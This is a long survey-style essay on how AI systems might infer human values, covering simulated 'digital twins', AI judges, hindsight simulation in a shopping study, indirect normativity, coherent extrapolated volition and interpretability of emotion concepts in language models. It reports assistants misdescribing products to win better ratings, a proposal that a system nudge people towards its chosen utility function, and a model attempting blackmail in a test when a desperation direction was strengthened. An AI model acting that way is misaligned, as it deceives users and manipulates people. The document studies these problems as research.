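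Simulated people are also too alike. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of 164 measures, and on average they were closer to the answers of a model given no information about the person than to the person's own. Richer information and a newer model can improve this. In the study by Park and colleagues, simulations based on demographics had 70% of the real spread of answers, and those based on interviews and surveys had 87%. The simulations with more information also matched the person more often than they matched a demographic stereotype. But they exaggerated experimental effects about fivefold, so a system that used them to predict how people would respond to a change would greatly overestimate the reaction.

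This uniformity can harm people with unusual values. If 90 people want option A and 10 would hate it, twins that lean towards the typical answer may predict that all 100 want it. A system that relied on those predictions would then have no reason to make an exception or to ask people what they want. Peng and colleagues also found that twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. Park and colleagues found smaller gaps in accuracy between groups when the simulations used both interviews and surveys.

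Twins also make too few human errors. They correctly answered factual questions that their human counterparts got wrong, and they showed well-known biases mainly when the experiment was famous enough to appear in the model's training data. For example, they favoured the default option in a classic experiment but not in a new one. In the economic games, neither richer information nor extra training brought the simulations closer to how people behaved.

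A designer might welcome a twin without its owner's biases, but its answers may not show what the owner really values. Asked at bedtime, our man's twin might choose sleep over the series. But it might give the same answer for a man who had no bias and simply loved the series. The twin would then be repeating what sensible people are supposed to say, and its answer wouldn't be evidence of what either man values.

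### AI judges

Developers already train models on simulated reactions. They have a language model, rather than paid human raters, choose the better of two responses. This costs much less, and some studies have found that the resulting models perform about as well as those trained on human comparisons.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) checked one such judge against people. In each of ten shopping scenarios, 30 people dealt with the chatbots of two online stores and said which store they preferred. The judge, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, agreed with the majority in all ten scenarios. This result is encouraging but compatible with a true agreement rate as low as about 70%. Agreement with the majority also gives little information about the people who disagreed with it.

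A judge that accurately predicts people's ratings copies their faults as well as their good judgement. If raters like flattery or miss a hidden error, a judge that predicts them perfectly will reward answers that flatter or contain such errors. Liang and colleagues asked whether a simulation could give raters something better to judge.

### Rating advice after simulating its consequences

People usually rate advice when the conversation ends, before they know how it turned out. Like the raters in Lang and colleagues' model, they judge by the outcome they expect, so an assistant can earn a better rating by making them too optimistic. In hindsight simulation, a model simulates what happens next, and the evaluator gives a rating only after seeing the result. The rating then reflects

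Σ P(s) U(s)

where U(s) is how well the customer's decision turns out if the world is in state s. P(s) is the probability of that state according to a world model, a program that predicts outcomes and never sees the conversation. The assistant can still influence what the customer decides to buy, but it can no longer improve its rating by misdescribing the product.

In the main experiment, a customer wants a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The assistant knows the features of three products, but the customer does not. After the conversation, the customer buys one product or none, and the world model shows whether the purchase has the feature. The evaluator then picks the better of two such experiences. A language model played both customer and evaluator, and the researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for training.

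They could check the results because they knew the facts about every product. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,860 when the cheapest suitable product cost $1,438 scored 0.77. The table shows results for one assistant, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

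| When the evaluator judged the advice | Satisfaction | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After a large model simulated the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After the assistant's own, smaller model simulated it | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With immediate ratings, the simulated customers were almost perfectly satisfied even though at least 71% of them had bought something that didn't meet their needs. In one conversation, the assistant claimed that the cheapest television had 8K resolution, although its description didn't specify the resolution. An assistant trained with hindsight recommended the cheapest television that did have 8K. Hindsight helped even when a weaker model simulated the outcomes, because that model's mistakes did not depend on what the assistant had told the customer.

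The researchers then tested two trained assistants on 200 real people, who were given a shopping task and could return what they bought. After learning whether the product met their requirement, people rated the assistant trained on immediate ratings 2.65 out of 5 and the one trained with hindsight 3.71. They regretted 64% of purchases made with the first assistant and 23% of those made with the second. Because they weren't spending their own money on something they needed, the study is stronger evidence that the method reduces false claims than that it serves people's values.

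Hindsight corrects only the errors that the simulation reveals. In one case, a $950 dishwasher and a $770 dishwasher both met a customer's requirement. The assistant trained with hindsight said that only the $950 one did, and the customer bought it. The outcome looked fine because the simulation showed only whether the purchased dishwasher had the required feature, not whether the alternatives did. Showing evaluators the facts about all the products would fix this, but nobody has a complete list of those facts outside a simulated shop.

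The simulation also has to look far enough ahead. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each step counts for γ times as much as the one before, stopping after N steps can misjudge the difference between two policies by up to

γ^(N+1) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9, the whole future is worth at most 10. Stopping after 10 steps could leave an error of 3.1, while stopping after 50 would leave an error below 0.05. These figures assume that the simulation is accurate, which is harder to achieve for steps further in the future.

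Simulated hindsight can't settle which of a person's judgments should count. Showing the man a simulation of the next day before he rated an evening would bring his rating closer to his morning complaints, but trusting those complaints is a normative assumption. Hindsight also may not reveal that Bob was manipulated, since he might look back on his conversion to conspiracy theories with approval.

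### Searching for a high prediction

A system that searches for the best predicted reaction will tend to find the predictor's rare errors, as happens with reward models. Suppose 1% of possible videos fool a model into predicting more pleasure than any honest video could produce. A system that picked a video at random would be fooled 1% of the time. If it chose the highest prediction among 100 random videos, the probability would be

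1 − 0.99^100 = 63%

With 1,000 videos, the system would almost certainly be fooled, although the model's accuracy on random videos would be the same.

An accurate prediction of the wrong quantity causes similar trouble. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that systems could aim for a healthy variety of emotions, which they measure as

exp(−Σ yᵢ log yᵢ)

where yᵢ is the share of a viewer's response that emotion i makes up. A video that evokes two emotions equally scores 2. The highest possible score is 27, for a video that evokes horror, boredom and disgust as strongly as joy. Counting only positive emotions, as the researchers also suggest, would rule out that particular video, but a system would then search for whatever scored highest under the new rule.

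Developers can ask real people to check what a system has found, but this works only if they can see the problem. In the shopping study, customers who rated the assistants straight after the conversation gave 3.74 out of 5 to the one trained on immediate ratings and 3.69 to the one trained with hindsight. They could distinguish the two assistants only after they knew what they had bought.

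## Asking what a simulated person would conclude

The shoppers who rated an assistant before they knew what they had bought might have rated it differently if they had known. People might revise many other evaluations too if they had more information, more time and a clearer head. Some researchers therefore propose that an AI system should act on the conclusion a person would reach after long reflection in good conditions, even though nobody has carried out that reflection. This is a form of indirect normativity, which EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* describes as specifying an AI system's values indirectly, for example through what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions.

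Any such proposal needs a model of a person, conditions for it to think in, a question for it to answer and a rule for using the answer. For the man with the television series, designers might specify a copy of him as he is at noon and give the copy a year to study records of his days and evenings. They would then ask it how much an episode and a night's sleep are each worth to him, and have the system act on the figures. The designers would no longer have to decide whether to rely on his choices at night or his complaints in the morning, because the copy would weigh both. But they would have to assume that the copy's conclusion correctly measures the man's values, and that noon is a fair time to copy him.

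### Christiano's formalisation

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano turned this idea into a mathematical definition in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). He wrote that he didn't consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, but that it was, as far as he knew, the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if a system pursued it without restrictions.

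The first step is to specify a person. *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, explains that researchers would collect high-resolution data about someone, and that the simplest system matching the data would count as that person. If x stands for everything the person saw and heard during the recording, and y for how they responded, one way to write this is

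H = the shortest program q for which q(x) = y

This is the same measure of simplicity that failed to separate people's values from their biases. The task is easier here because H only has to reproduce the person's policy, π, without dividing it into a planner and a reward function. The simulated person has to work out which of their own choices were mistakes.

The second step is to define a virtual environment for H, also mathematically. The simulated person has a very powerful computer, can create copies of himself, and may spend centuries thinking about what is good. Copies could check one another's arguments, and the person could return to a saved copy if a line of thought went badly wrong. In the third step, the person writes down a utility function, U, which gives every outcome a number for how good it is, and U becomes the system's goal.

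Nobody has to run any of this. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a critical blog post, compares the definition of U to "the number of primes less than 2^(2^100)". Nobody will ever count those primes, but mathematicians know that about one in every 9 × 10^29 numbers below that limit is prime. A system could likewise form beliefs about U without calculating it. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* writes the goal as

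U(w) = how good I would judge the world w to be after an idealised process of reflection

and would have the system choose the action a with the highest expected value, E[U(w) | do(a)]. As in an assistance game, the system would weigh the possible answers by their probabilities. It could improve those probabilities by questioning the man, or by studying people who gave up similar habits.

This arrangement removes one motive for manipulation. *Superintelligence 21* contrasts a system whose goal is to hear its owner say "friendly" with one that treats the word as evidence about what its goal is. Tricking the owner into saying it would help the first system but only spoil the second's evidence. In Christiano's proposal, the goal depends on old recordings and mathematics, so nothing the system did to the real man could change it. The system's behaviour could still influence its goal if the simulated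 person decides what to write by predicting how the system will respond. The person could avoid this by ignoring the system, but might want its help.

A brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces a particular brain closely enough to think as its owner does, would supply the person more directly. Researchers could test one by giving it and its owner the same problems for a week, and could then run it and read its answer. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and language models that imitate people from interviews still predict their answers less accurately than people's own repeated answers do. Christiano's definition doesn't require emulation, but the system must be able to reason well about a mind it cannot run.

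### Coherent extrapolated volition

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed a goal of this kind eight years earlier, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He imagines a man named Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but Yudkowsky says his "volition" is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew the facts.

Coherent extrapolated volition applies this idea to all of humanity. A system would act on what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together. More knowledge would correct Fred's choice of box. Faster thinking would help someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who would find a method using three ropes and a teddy bear if they thought for another week.

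The third condition is more controversial. Suppose Fred decides to kill a man named Steve, and says it is because Steve hurts people. The system examines Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve and that his stated reason is a rationalisation. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred he would be horrified by his decision, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. Yudkowsky includes the last condition because people form their views among other people, and extrapolating each person in isolation would miss this.

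Yudkowsky describes three ways an extrapolation can be unreliable. It has spread if it leads to many possible answers. It has muddle if the answers conflict, as when someone would reject a banana if they got one and complain if they didn't. The man with the television series would be muddled if he also complained on the mornings after he went to sleep. Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now, ranging from results they would readily agree with to results they would find incomprehensible.

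Distance weakens a reason to do something more than a reason not to. If there is an 80% chance that people's remote future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand, the system should not fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Agreement between people depends on strength as well as numbers, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%.

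Yudkowsky meant the procedure only as a starting point. It would first work out what procedure people would prefer, and could then rewrite itself or shut down. Two days after drafting the essay, he decided that the rules about agreement might not belong in the initial procedure, because they could make it too hard to replace.

Yudkowsky's design specifies which changes to a person count as improvements. Christiano's lets the simulated person decide, which requires fewer assumptions from the designers but gives one individual much more influence. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* prefers Yudkowsky's design for this reason, calling it more democratic.

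### Ideal advisers

Both proposals resemble older philosophical theories about what is good for a person. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly considers the relevant facts. A desire to smoke might not survive this, but some harmless desires might not either. Someone who kept picturing digestion in detail could lose their appetite, and that wouldn't show that eating was bad for them.

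Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) instead uses an idealized version of a person as an adviser. A traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who has full information about Lonnie and reasons without error. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear liquids.

The change matters because a fully informed person may want different things for himself. A fully informed version of the man would already know how his series ends and might not want to watch it. He could still want the real man, who doesn't know the ending, to enjoy finding out.

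| | Railton's adviser | Christiano's formalisation | Coherent extrapolated volition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | One person, idealised | One person, as the shortest program that matches the data | All of humanity |
| Conditions | Full information and no errors of reasoning | A virtual environment with vast computing power and copies | More knowledge, faster thought, and growth towards the people they wish to be |
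| Question | What should my actual self want? | What should the system's utility function be? | What should the system do, and what should replace this procedure? |
| Use of the answer | It defines what is good for that person | The system maximises its best estimate of the answer | The system acts where people's wishes agree |

### No single place to compare lives from

An adviser who compares whole lives has to know what each is like. David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), objects that nobody could know this for every life at once. For example, someone who remembers living in a city can't experience the life of an Amish woman who has never learned what the outside world offers, because not knowing about the alternatives is part of her experience. A written description wouldn't convey how her life feels to her.

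The adviser could instead live each life in turn, forgetting the previous ones, and recover all the memories at the end. But memories are an unreliable guide to how something felt, as Kahneman and colleagues' work on remembered utility shows. The order of the lives might also affect how the adviser remembers them.

Another reply is to use several advisers who know one life each, but they would then have to settle their disagreements. Suppose an adviser who has lived life A rates it 9 and life B 6, while one who has lived life B rates A at 4 and B at 8. B scores higher in total, 14 to 13. If the first adviser's ratings count for half as much again, A scores higher, 17.5 to 17. The result depends on the weights, and the advisers' experience doesn't determine what the weights should be.

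Sobel's objection is a bigger problem for a theory of what is good for people than for a system with modest tasks. The man has lived through both kinds of night many times, so his copy can compare them without any exotic experience. The objection becomes serious when a powerful system decides how whole societies should live.

### Advice from a stranger

Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) objects that absorbing so much information would change a person's character, and it isn't clear why the changed person's opinion should have authority over the original person. Yudkowsky recognises the same difficulty in his example of Fred, a hunter-gatherer who would need years of education before he could say anything about how to program an AI system. Yudkowsky asks whether today's Fred would recognise any of the people he might become. Sobel adds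 that the adviser might see the actual person's limited life as we would see our own after a severe brain injury, and conclude that the person would be better off dead.

Yudkowsky would allow very little extrapolation among friends. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should accept his answer, because people are bad at extrapolating and too eager to run one another's lives. He would let an AI system extrapolate further, and relies on the distance between present and extrapolated selves to limit the influence of strange advice. But his rule still gives distant selves considerable power to forbid things. He suggests that future people may consider it a crime to keep chimpanzees in cages, or even to send children to school. A system following his rule could therefore close the schools for reasons parents couldn't understand.

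A better answer to Rosati is to let people choose the conditions of their own reflection. Yudkowsky's definition includes this, since it counts only the desires a person would want counted. Someone who chose the conditions has a reason to respect the result. But some people may choose badly. A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* argues that people's moral views depend heavily on the status games around them, and that some of those games make people want to protect their views from any further reflection. A system that respected this wish would have nothing to extrapolate, and if it overrode the wish, the person would no longer have that reason to respect the result.

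### Where reflection starts and how long it lasts

The conditions of the simulation may also determine what the person concludes. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* asks whether the simulated person should get hungry. Hunger makes people less charitable and less able to think, but knowing what suffering is like may be part of why they care about others. Designers would face similar questions about the person's body and surroundings, and about how many years they spend thinking. The post argues that each technical decision involves a hidden ethical decision.

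The usual defence is that reflection might converge. *What are we assuming about utility functions?* states this assumption for a single human, which is that a person's values would approach some utility function if they had enough time and resources to reflect. If this holds across a wide range of conditions, designers can get some details wrong without spoiling the result. Nobody has tested the assumption over anything like centuries of thought. Even if it were true of every individual, different people could still converge on different values.

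A long reflection also gives mistakes time to accumulate. Suppose that each year brings a 0.5% chance of a serious error. If the person never corrects one, the chance of an error after 300 years is

1 − 0.995^300 = 78%

But if the person has a 10% chance each year of finding and correcting an existing error, the chance of being in error at any given time settles at

0.005 / (0.005 + 0.10) = 5%

So a long reflection can be reliable as long as the person keeps noticing mistakes. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* criticises reflective equilibrium, where someone adjusts their principles and judgements until they fit together, because its test for being finished is self-referential. If the simulated person became dogmatic in year 40, the 10% would fall to zero, and they would report that they were satisfied. Fresh copies could check the person's work, but they would share the biases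 the original started with.

Christiano has also described a system that needs much less reflection. For each possible action, it would estimate how highly an overseer named Hugh would rate that action if he considered it at length, and take the one with the highest estimate. Errors would have less time to build up, but the system would be limited by Hugh's understanding. In chess, it would make the moves Hugh thought were good, even if better ones existed.

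### A flawed specification of the person

The first step in Christiano's proposal, finding the shortest program that matches the data, can go wrong. Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, warns that if a deterministic universe has a short description, the best specification of someone's behaviour will consist mostly of that description. Suppose describing a brain directly takes a trillion bits, while describing the laws of physics, the beginning of the universe and the person's location takes a million. The shortest program would then simulate the universe and read off what the person did. It would match the recordings perfectly, but it could ignore the inputs x, and so might not predict what the person would do in a virtual environment they never entered. Christiano also considers the case where an agent with far greater resources is simulating the person. The shortest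 program might then describe that agent's world, and the agent could decide what the "person" says next.

More varied data would rule out many bad models, since a badly wrong model of a brain would soon mispredict the recordings. But no recording covers centuries in a virtual environment, so models that agree on all the data could still make different predictions about such a period. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* adds that if the process produced a utility function slightly different from the right one, a system that maximised it could behave very differently.

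One reply is that the simulated person doesn't need to write a complete theory of value. They could tell the system to protect real people, avoid irreversible changes and ask before doing anything important. Yudkowsky similarly says that the programmers of his own procedure need only a satisfactory first version, because the procedure can improve itself. A proposal of this kind could still work if the model were wrong about the person's taste in music, but not if it were wrong about whether they would want anyone else consulted.

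### The moral standing of the simulated person

A sufficiently accurate simulation of a person might be conscious. If it is, isolating it for centuries and deleting the copies whose reasoning went wrong could be a serious harm. Christiano's definition avoids this in principle because nobody has to run the simulation, but a system that needed an accurate estimate of its result might run something close to it. A commenter on *Superintelligence 21* raises this problem, called "mind crime", against a different proposal, by Bostrom, in which a system adopts the values of AI systems elsewhere in the universe. The easiest way to model another civilisation accurately might be to simulate its members in full.

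For many questions, the system wouldn't need such detail. It could conclude, without simulating anyone, that most people would object to creating thousands of suffering copies. A cruder model is also less likely to be conscious, but it would probably be least accurate on unfamiliar moral questions, where the reflection was supposed to help most.

Consent offers only partial protection. The man might agree to the procedure before the recording, but his copy might want to stop after fifty years. If the designers let the copy stop, they would get an unfinished answer. If they refused, they would be asking someone held against his will to judge what is good for people.

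## Finding values inside a model of a human

If a model of a person is accurate enough to stand in for them, designers could perhaps look inside it for the part that represents the person's values, instead of confining a copy of the person in a virtual environment and waiting for its judgment. This would avoid the moral problem of confining the copy, but it assumes that the model has such a part.

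### Why accurate prediction is not enough

Imagine three models that predict how the man will spend each night. Two contain the rival explanations of his choices, one in which he values the episode more and one in which he values sleep more but feels an immediate pull. The last contains only the instruction "episode, 80%". Training usually judges a model by the average of −ln P, where P is the probability it gave to what the person did. All three models get the same score:

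−0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 = 0.50

Training on prediction alone therefore can't favour one over another, and nothing in the third represents a value, a belief or a bias. A network trained on the man's whole life would be much richer, and would probably contain some summary of his tastes, because such summaries help with prediction. But they could take any form that improves prediction, and they would be unlabelled. A quantity that rises whenever he is about to start an episode might represent the value, the pull or their sum.

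A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* gives an extreme case of this: Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the state of every particle in someone's brain. The demon could use physics to predict which button the person will press, without using the idea that people want things. It might also find that idea a poor explanation, because physics predicts much more. The commenter would therefore ask the demon to model people by their own standards of what counts as a belief or a desire.

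### Steiner's trade-off

The alignment researcher Charlie Steiner argues that designers face a trade-off between models with clearly marked values and models that are realistic about psychology. The simplest way to get marked values is to write a model with one part for beliefs and another for values, and then tune both to fit the data. If the model also assumes that people choose optimally, it has to treat buying lottery tickets, driving without a seatbelt and falling for advertisements as optimal choices. It will then represent lottery tickets and driving without a seatbelt as valuable in themselves. If people do less than they could to prevent human extinction, it will represent them as caring little about extinction.

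Designers can fix this by having the model allow for laziness, bias and poor foresight. But each addition makes people's behavior weaker evidence of their values, so more sets of values fit the same data. Researchers often want a guarantee that the method would find the right values if people really worked as the model assumes. According to Steiner, even fairly mild models of bias lose this guarantee as they become more complex.

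Neural networks often have far more adjustable parameters than their training data can determine, yet they can still work well on new cases. Engineers help by stopping training early or by penalising some solutions, such as those with large weights. Steiner considers whether a similar penalty could favour models that describe people as people describe one another. He doubts that a generic penalty would be enough, because the human idea of wanting something is too messy. A penalty designed for the purpose might be so complicated that it would itself have to be learned, and designers would then need a way to teach it.

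Steiner used to think that the right kind of model, trained for accuracy, would learn human values automatically. He came to suspect that any model flexible enough to learn those values is also flexible enough to predict people in a very non-human way. If so, designers would have to train models explicitly to take what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, which means explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires.

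This argument gives a good reason not to rely on accuracy alone, but it doesn't prove that accurate models always lack recognisable values. Language models are a promising case, because they learn from text in which people constantly explain one another in terms of wants and regrets. Steiner points out that a model trained only to predict the next word can still answer a history question, since the right answer is often the most likely continuation. Designers could likewise ask a model what the man wants without finding the part that stores it. But they would get an answer that people would be likely to write, which is the same problem as with digital twins that repeat what sensible people are supposed to say.

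### If there is no true utility function

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that we cannot determine a person's true reward function from their behaviour. Steiner replies that people may not have one. A utility function is part of a way of describing people, which is useful because it predicts a lot from a little information. If we know that a woman wants to catch a train, we can predict that she will run when she is late and take a taxi when the bus doesn't come, without knowing anything about her neurons.

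On this view, an AI system can only model people in better or worse ways, judged by how they want to be modelled, because it has no hidden set of actual preferences to check its answer against. This standard would exclude the conclusion that people love driving without seatbelts, even though it fits their behaviour. It would also exclude the mirror image of people's values, which can't be excluded by judging models on predictive usefulness because it makes the same predictions.

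Steiner is optimistic that a machine could become as good as people at working out what others want. But people make these judgements about local questions, such as what a friend would like for dinner, and he is slightly pessimistic about extending them to assign a number to every possible history of the universe. He thinks a better reasoner would improve on people by applying people's own views about which reasons are good and which habits are biases.

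His reply changes what designers should look for, but they still need a normative assumption, namely that an interpretation is right if it meets human standards. This may be as reasonable as assuming that the future will resemble the past, but it helps little where the standards conflict. People could disagree about whether the man's late-night wish is a value or a lapse, and there may be no further fact about him that settles the question.

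### Armstrong's synthesis of partial preferences

Stuart Armstrong, one of the two researchers who proved the theorem, proposes looking at how people compare situations in their minds. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes his plan as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which the AI system does most of the inferring and people supply the right assumptions. The plan starts with partial preferences, which are mental comparisons between situations that differ in a single respect, such as being mugged in an alley and walking through it safely.

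The theorem doesn't rule this out, because two people can behave identically and still make different comparisons. Armstrong acknowledges that treating the comparisons as a person's preferences is itself a normative assumption. The input is all the comparisons the person makes at about one moment, plus those they would make if asked.

| Step | What the system does | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Works out how the person would answer brief hypothetical questions | A question can create the preference it asks about |
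| Weigh | Estimates how strong each comparison is | Different comparisons need a common scale |
| Generalise | Groups similar comparisons and extends each group to every possible situation | Concepts such as "natural" may break down in unfamiliar situations |
| Adjust | Changes the weights to reflect the person's preferences about their own preferences | Some of these may refer to themselves or to one another in a circle |
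| Combine | Adds everything up into one utility function | The result depends on many choices made in the earlier steps |

*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* explains that the adjustment starts with the most abstract preferences and works down, and that the system updates its procedure after each level.

Suppose that the man prefers watching another episode to stopping, with a weight of 3, and being rested to being tired, with a weight of 2.5. The total favours the episode. But he also wishes he were less impulsive, which reduces the first weight. If the reduction is more than a sixth, the total favours sleep. The result therefore depends on how strong the wish is, and it may be stronger at breakfast than at midnight. Armstrong takes preferences from a single moment, partly so that the system can't gain by changing them, but someone still has to choose that moment.

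Generalising is probably the hardest step. One critic of the plan says he values pleasant conscious experiences but doesn't know which physical systems have them. Grouping similar comparisons wouldn't tell a system whether an unfamiliar kind of mind counts. Armstrong agrees that standard machine learning can't yet do this, and treats it as part of the problem of connecting a person's concepts to the world.

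He argues that even a crude version would avoid obvious disasters. For example, a system might evaluate a plan to end all human contact because contact sometimes hurts. Many people's strong preferences would count against this plan, and a capable system would detect those preferences. The argument is plausible for disasters that people can recognise, but a crude version would offer less protection against subtle errors in the weights.

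Armstrong also suggests that if people rejected a safe utility function only because a machine had told them it was theirs, the system might be right to nudge them towards accepting it. Readers objected that people who discovered the nudging would stop trusting the system. The suggestion is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the plan, because people's objections are some of the best evidence that the synthesis has gone wrong.

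### Ku's decision algorithm

Ku's project, MetaEthical.AI, begins with the brain's physical workings. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* sets out its procedure as computer code. The procedure assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the adult human brains in it.

For each brain, the system searches for a decision algorithm, which is a structure of beliefs, preferences and rules for acting on them. A candidate needs a map, m, that translates states of the brain into states of the algorithm. If b is the brain's present state, T gives its next state and D gives the algorithm's next state, the requirement is roughly

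m(T(b)) = D(m(b))

For an algorithm to model a brain, letting the brain run and then translating the result into the algorithm's terms must give the same answer as translating first and then running the algorithm. Many algorithms could pass this test. According to *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, the best one compresses the brain's workings well, has coherent beliefs, acts sensibly on its preferences and explains as much as possible.

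Requiring sensible action excludes the mirror image. But this requirement is also a normative assumption, and it could make the man look more rational than he is by treating the pull of the next episode as something he values. Ku's next stage is supposed to correct such errors. The algorithm includes higher-order preferences about what to value and how to decide. The system simulates every way the person's life and thinking might continue, and combines the resulting values. A continuation counts for more if it is likely, satisfies the person's own higher-order standards and leaves the person recognisably the same. The system then finds a compromise between different people's values.

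Ku's proposal differs from Christiano's, in which a simulated person reflects with all their biases intact. Ku wants to extract only the part of a person's thinking that follows their own standards. The system must therefore distinguish reasoning from distortion, which Ku defines as any change in values that doesn't come from meeting those standards. A commenter on the summary objects that what one person considers a bias may be a matter of taste to another, and that people's distortions may be much of what makes them individuals.

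Ku replies that the standards needn't be the same for everyone. This answers part of the objection, but the man may have no standard that covers television at midnight, or he may have two that conflict, such as that people should plan ahead and that they shouldn't let plans spoil an evening. The procedure would still produce an answer, but the answer would depend largely on how Ku weights the continuations.

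The code can't run on any real computer, and Ku describes its complexity as possibly "super-duper exponentially exponential". At one point, only about 42% of its procedures had an automated test. Readers have also found gaps in the theory. For example, the original version ranked outcomes but not gambles, so it couldn't choose between a middling outcome and an even chance of the best or the worst. Ku agreed to change this. The project is useful because it makes the assumptions precise enough for people to find such mistakes, but there is no experimental evidence that the procedure would find anyone's values.

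### Kosoy's agent detector

Ku's system is given the locations of the brains at the start. Oesterheld (2016) asks the more basic question of what utility function an object has when it is simply part of the physical world. Under Vanessa Kosoy's proposal, an AI system would find both the people and their goals.

Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, provide one component, a mathematical operation called the bridge transform. It takes a hypothesis about the physical universe and determines which computations that universe is running. A person's mind would be one of them. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) adds a measure of how far a policy, π, behaves like an agent with a goal:

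agency(π) = max [K(as good as π) − K(U, M)]

Here U is a possible utility function and M a possible set of prior beliefs, and the system searches for the pair that makes the difference largest. K(U, M) is the length of the shortest program that describes the pair. K(as good as π) is the length of the shortest program for any policy that does at least as well as π, judged by U and M. A large difference means that the policy is hard to match and the goal is easy to describe.

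Suppose that a person's policy takes 1,200 bits to describe. The measure would treat some possible explanations of it as follows, with invented figures.

| What the person might want | Shortest program that does as well | Description of goal and beliefs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A realistic set of goals | 1,000 | 300 | 700 |
| Nothing | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| To do exactly what they do | 1,200 | 1,200 | 0 |
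| The opposite of the realistic goals | 10 | 300 | −290 |

The measure gives low scores to the kinds of explanation that made it impossible to infer values from behaviour. Wanting nothing scores badly because any policy achieves it. Wanting to do exactly what one does is hard to match, but it scores badly because describing that goal means describing the whole policy. If people wanted the opposite of their realistic goals, they would be doing so badly that a trivial program could match them. This avoids the theorem's conclusion by adding the assumption that people pursue their goals with some skill.

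The full procedure, which Kosoy called Physicalist Superimitation, considers many hypotheses about the universe. Under each one, the system lists the agents, identifies the user and infers what the user wants. It discards hypotheses with no user or more than one, then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility across the rest. To help it identify the user, designers could switch it on in a room with one person, who reads everything on its screen while it watches them through a camera. No other agent should have such a close causal connection to it. The designers would have to make sure nothing else in the room counted as an agent. The system serves the user as they were before it began to influence them, so it gains nothing by changing them.

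This measure has a serious flaw because, as a commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out, a short program can pursue a complicated goal by brute-force search if it has enough time. In the table, adding 200 bits of search instructions to the 300-bit description would give a 500-bit program. If that program did as well as the person, the score for the realistic goals would fall from 700 to 200. Kosoy accepts the point, regards the measure as a toy model and expects a better version to take running time into account.

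Another problem is that more than one set of goals may fit the user's behaviour. Kosoy conjectured that an ideal agent's behaviour would determine its utility function almost completely. A reader asked whether one could change the utility of situations the agent never enters without changing its behaviour, and Kosoy agreed that this refuted the conjecture as stated. Real people are harder still because they are far from ideal. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* concedes that a system might be able to infer goals perfectly only from an agent that already achieves them perfectly, and such an agent would need no help. With anyone less capable, errors in the inferred goals might cancel out the benefit of having the system pursue them more effectively.

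Applying the measure to the man's 100 nights would also reveal very little about his goal. "Always start the episode" and "always go to sleep" are both tiny programs, and each would achieve one of his two possible goals better than he does. Any evidence about which goal is his would have to come from other parts of his life.

Kosoy answers the objection that people don't have utility functions much as Steiner answers the impossibility theorem. The sun has no exact centre of mass, because nobody can say exactly which particles belong to it, but astronomers use the concept successfully. Similarly, asking whether an AI system is good for people assumes that they have fairly well-defined values. This justifies starting with a simple model of people, but it doesn't guarantee that the approximation will be good enough when a powerful system acts on it.

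### What researchers find inside language models

None of these procedures has located a real person's values, but researchers can examine language models that already predict what people say and feel. One common tool is a linear probe, which works like a value decoder but predicts a label, such as whether a character is afraid, from a network's internal activations instead of a brain recording. The probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations.

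*Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Tak et al., 2025) studies how several models infer what people feel from descriptions of events. Tak and colleagues found much of the relevant processing in the middle layers. They also found directions for appraisals, the judgements that some psychologists think produce emotions, such as whether an event was pleasant and who was responsible for it. Changing the activations along these directions altered the emotion the model inferred, broadly as the psychological theory predicts. This intervention is better evidence than a probe alone because it shows that the model's answers depend on the representation.

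Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotions, they had the model write stories about characters who felt it, then used the model's activations on those stories to find a direction for that emotion. They found that, in conversations, the model had distinct representations of the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's. Some of these emotion directions also affected the model's own behaviour. Strengthening the desperation direction, for example, made the model more likely to attempt blackmail in a test scenario.

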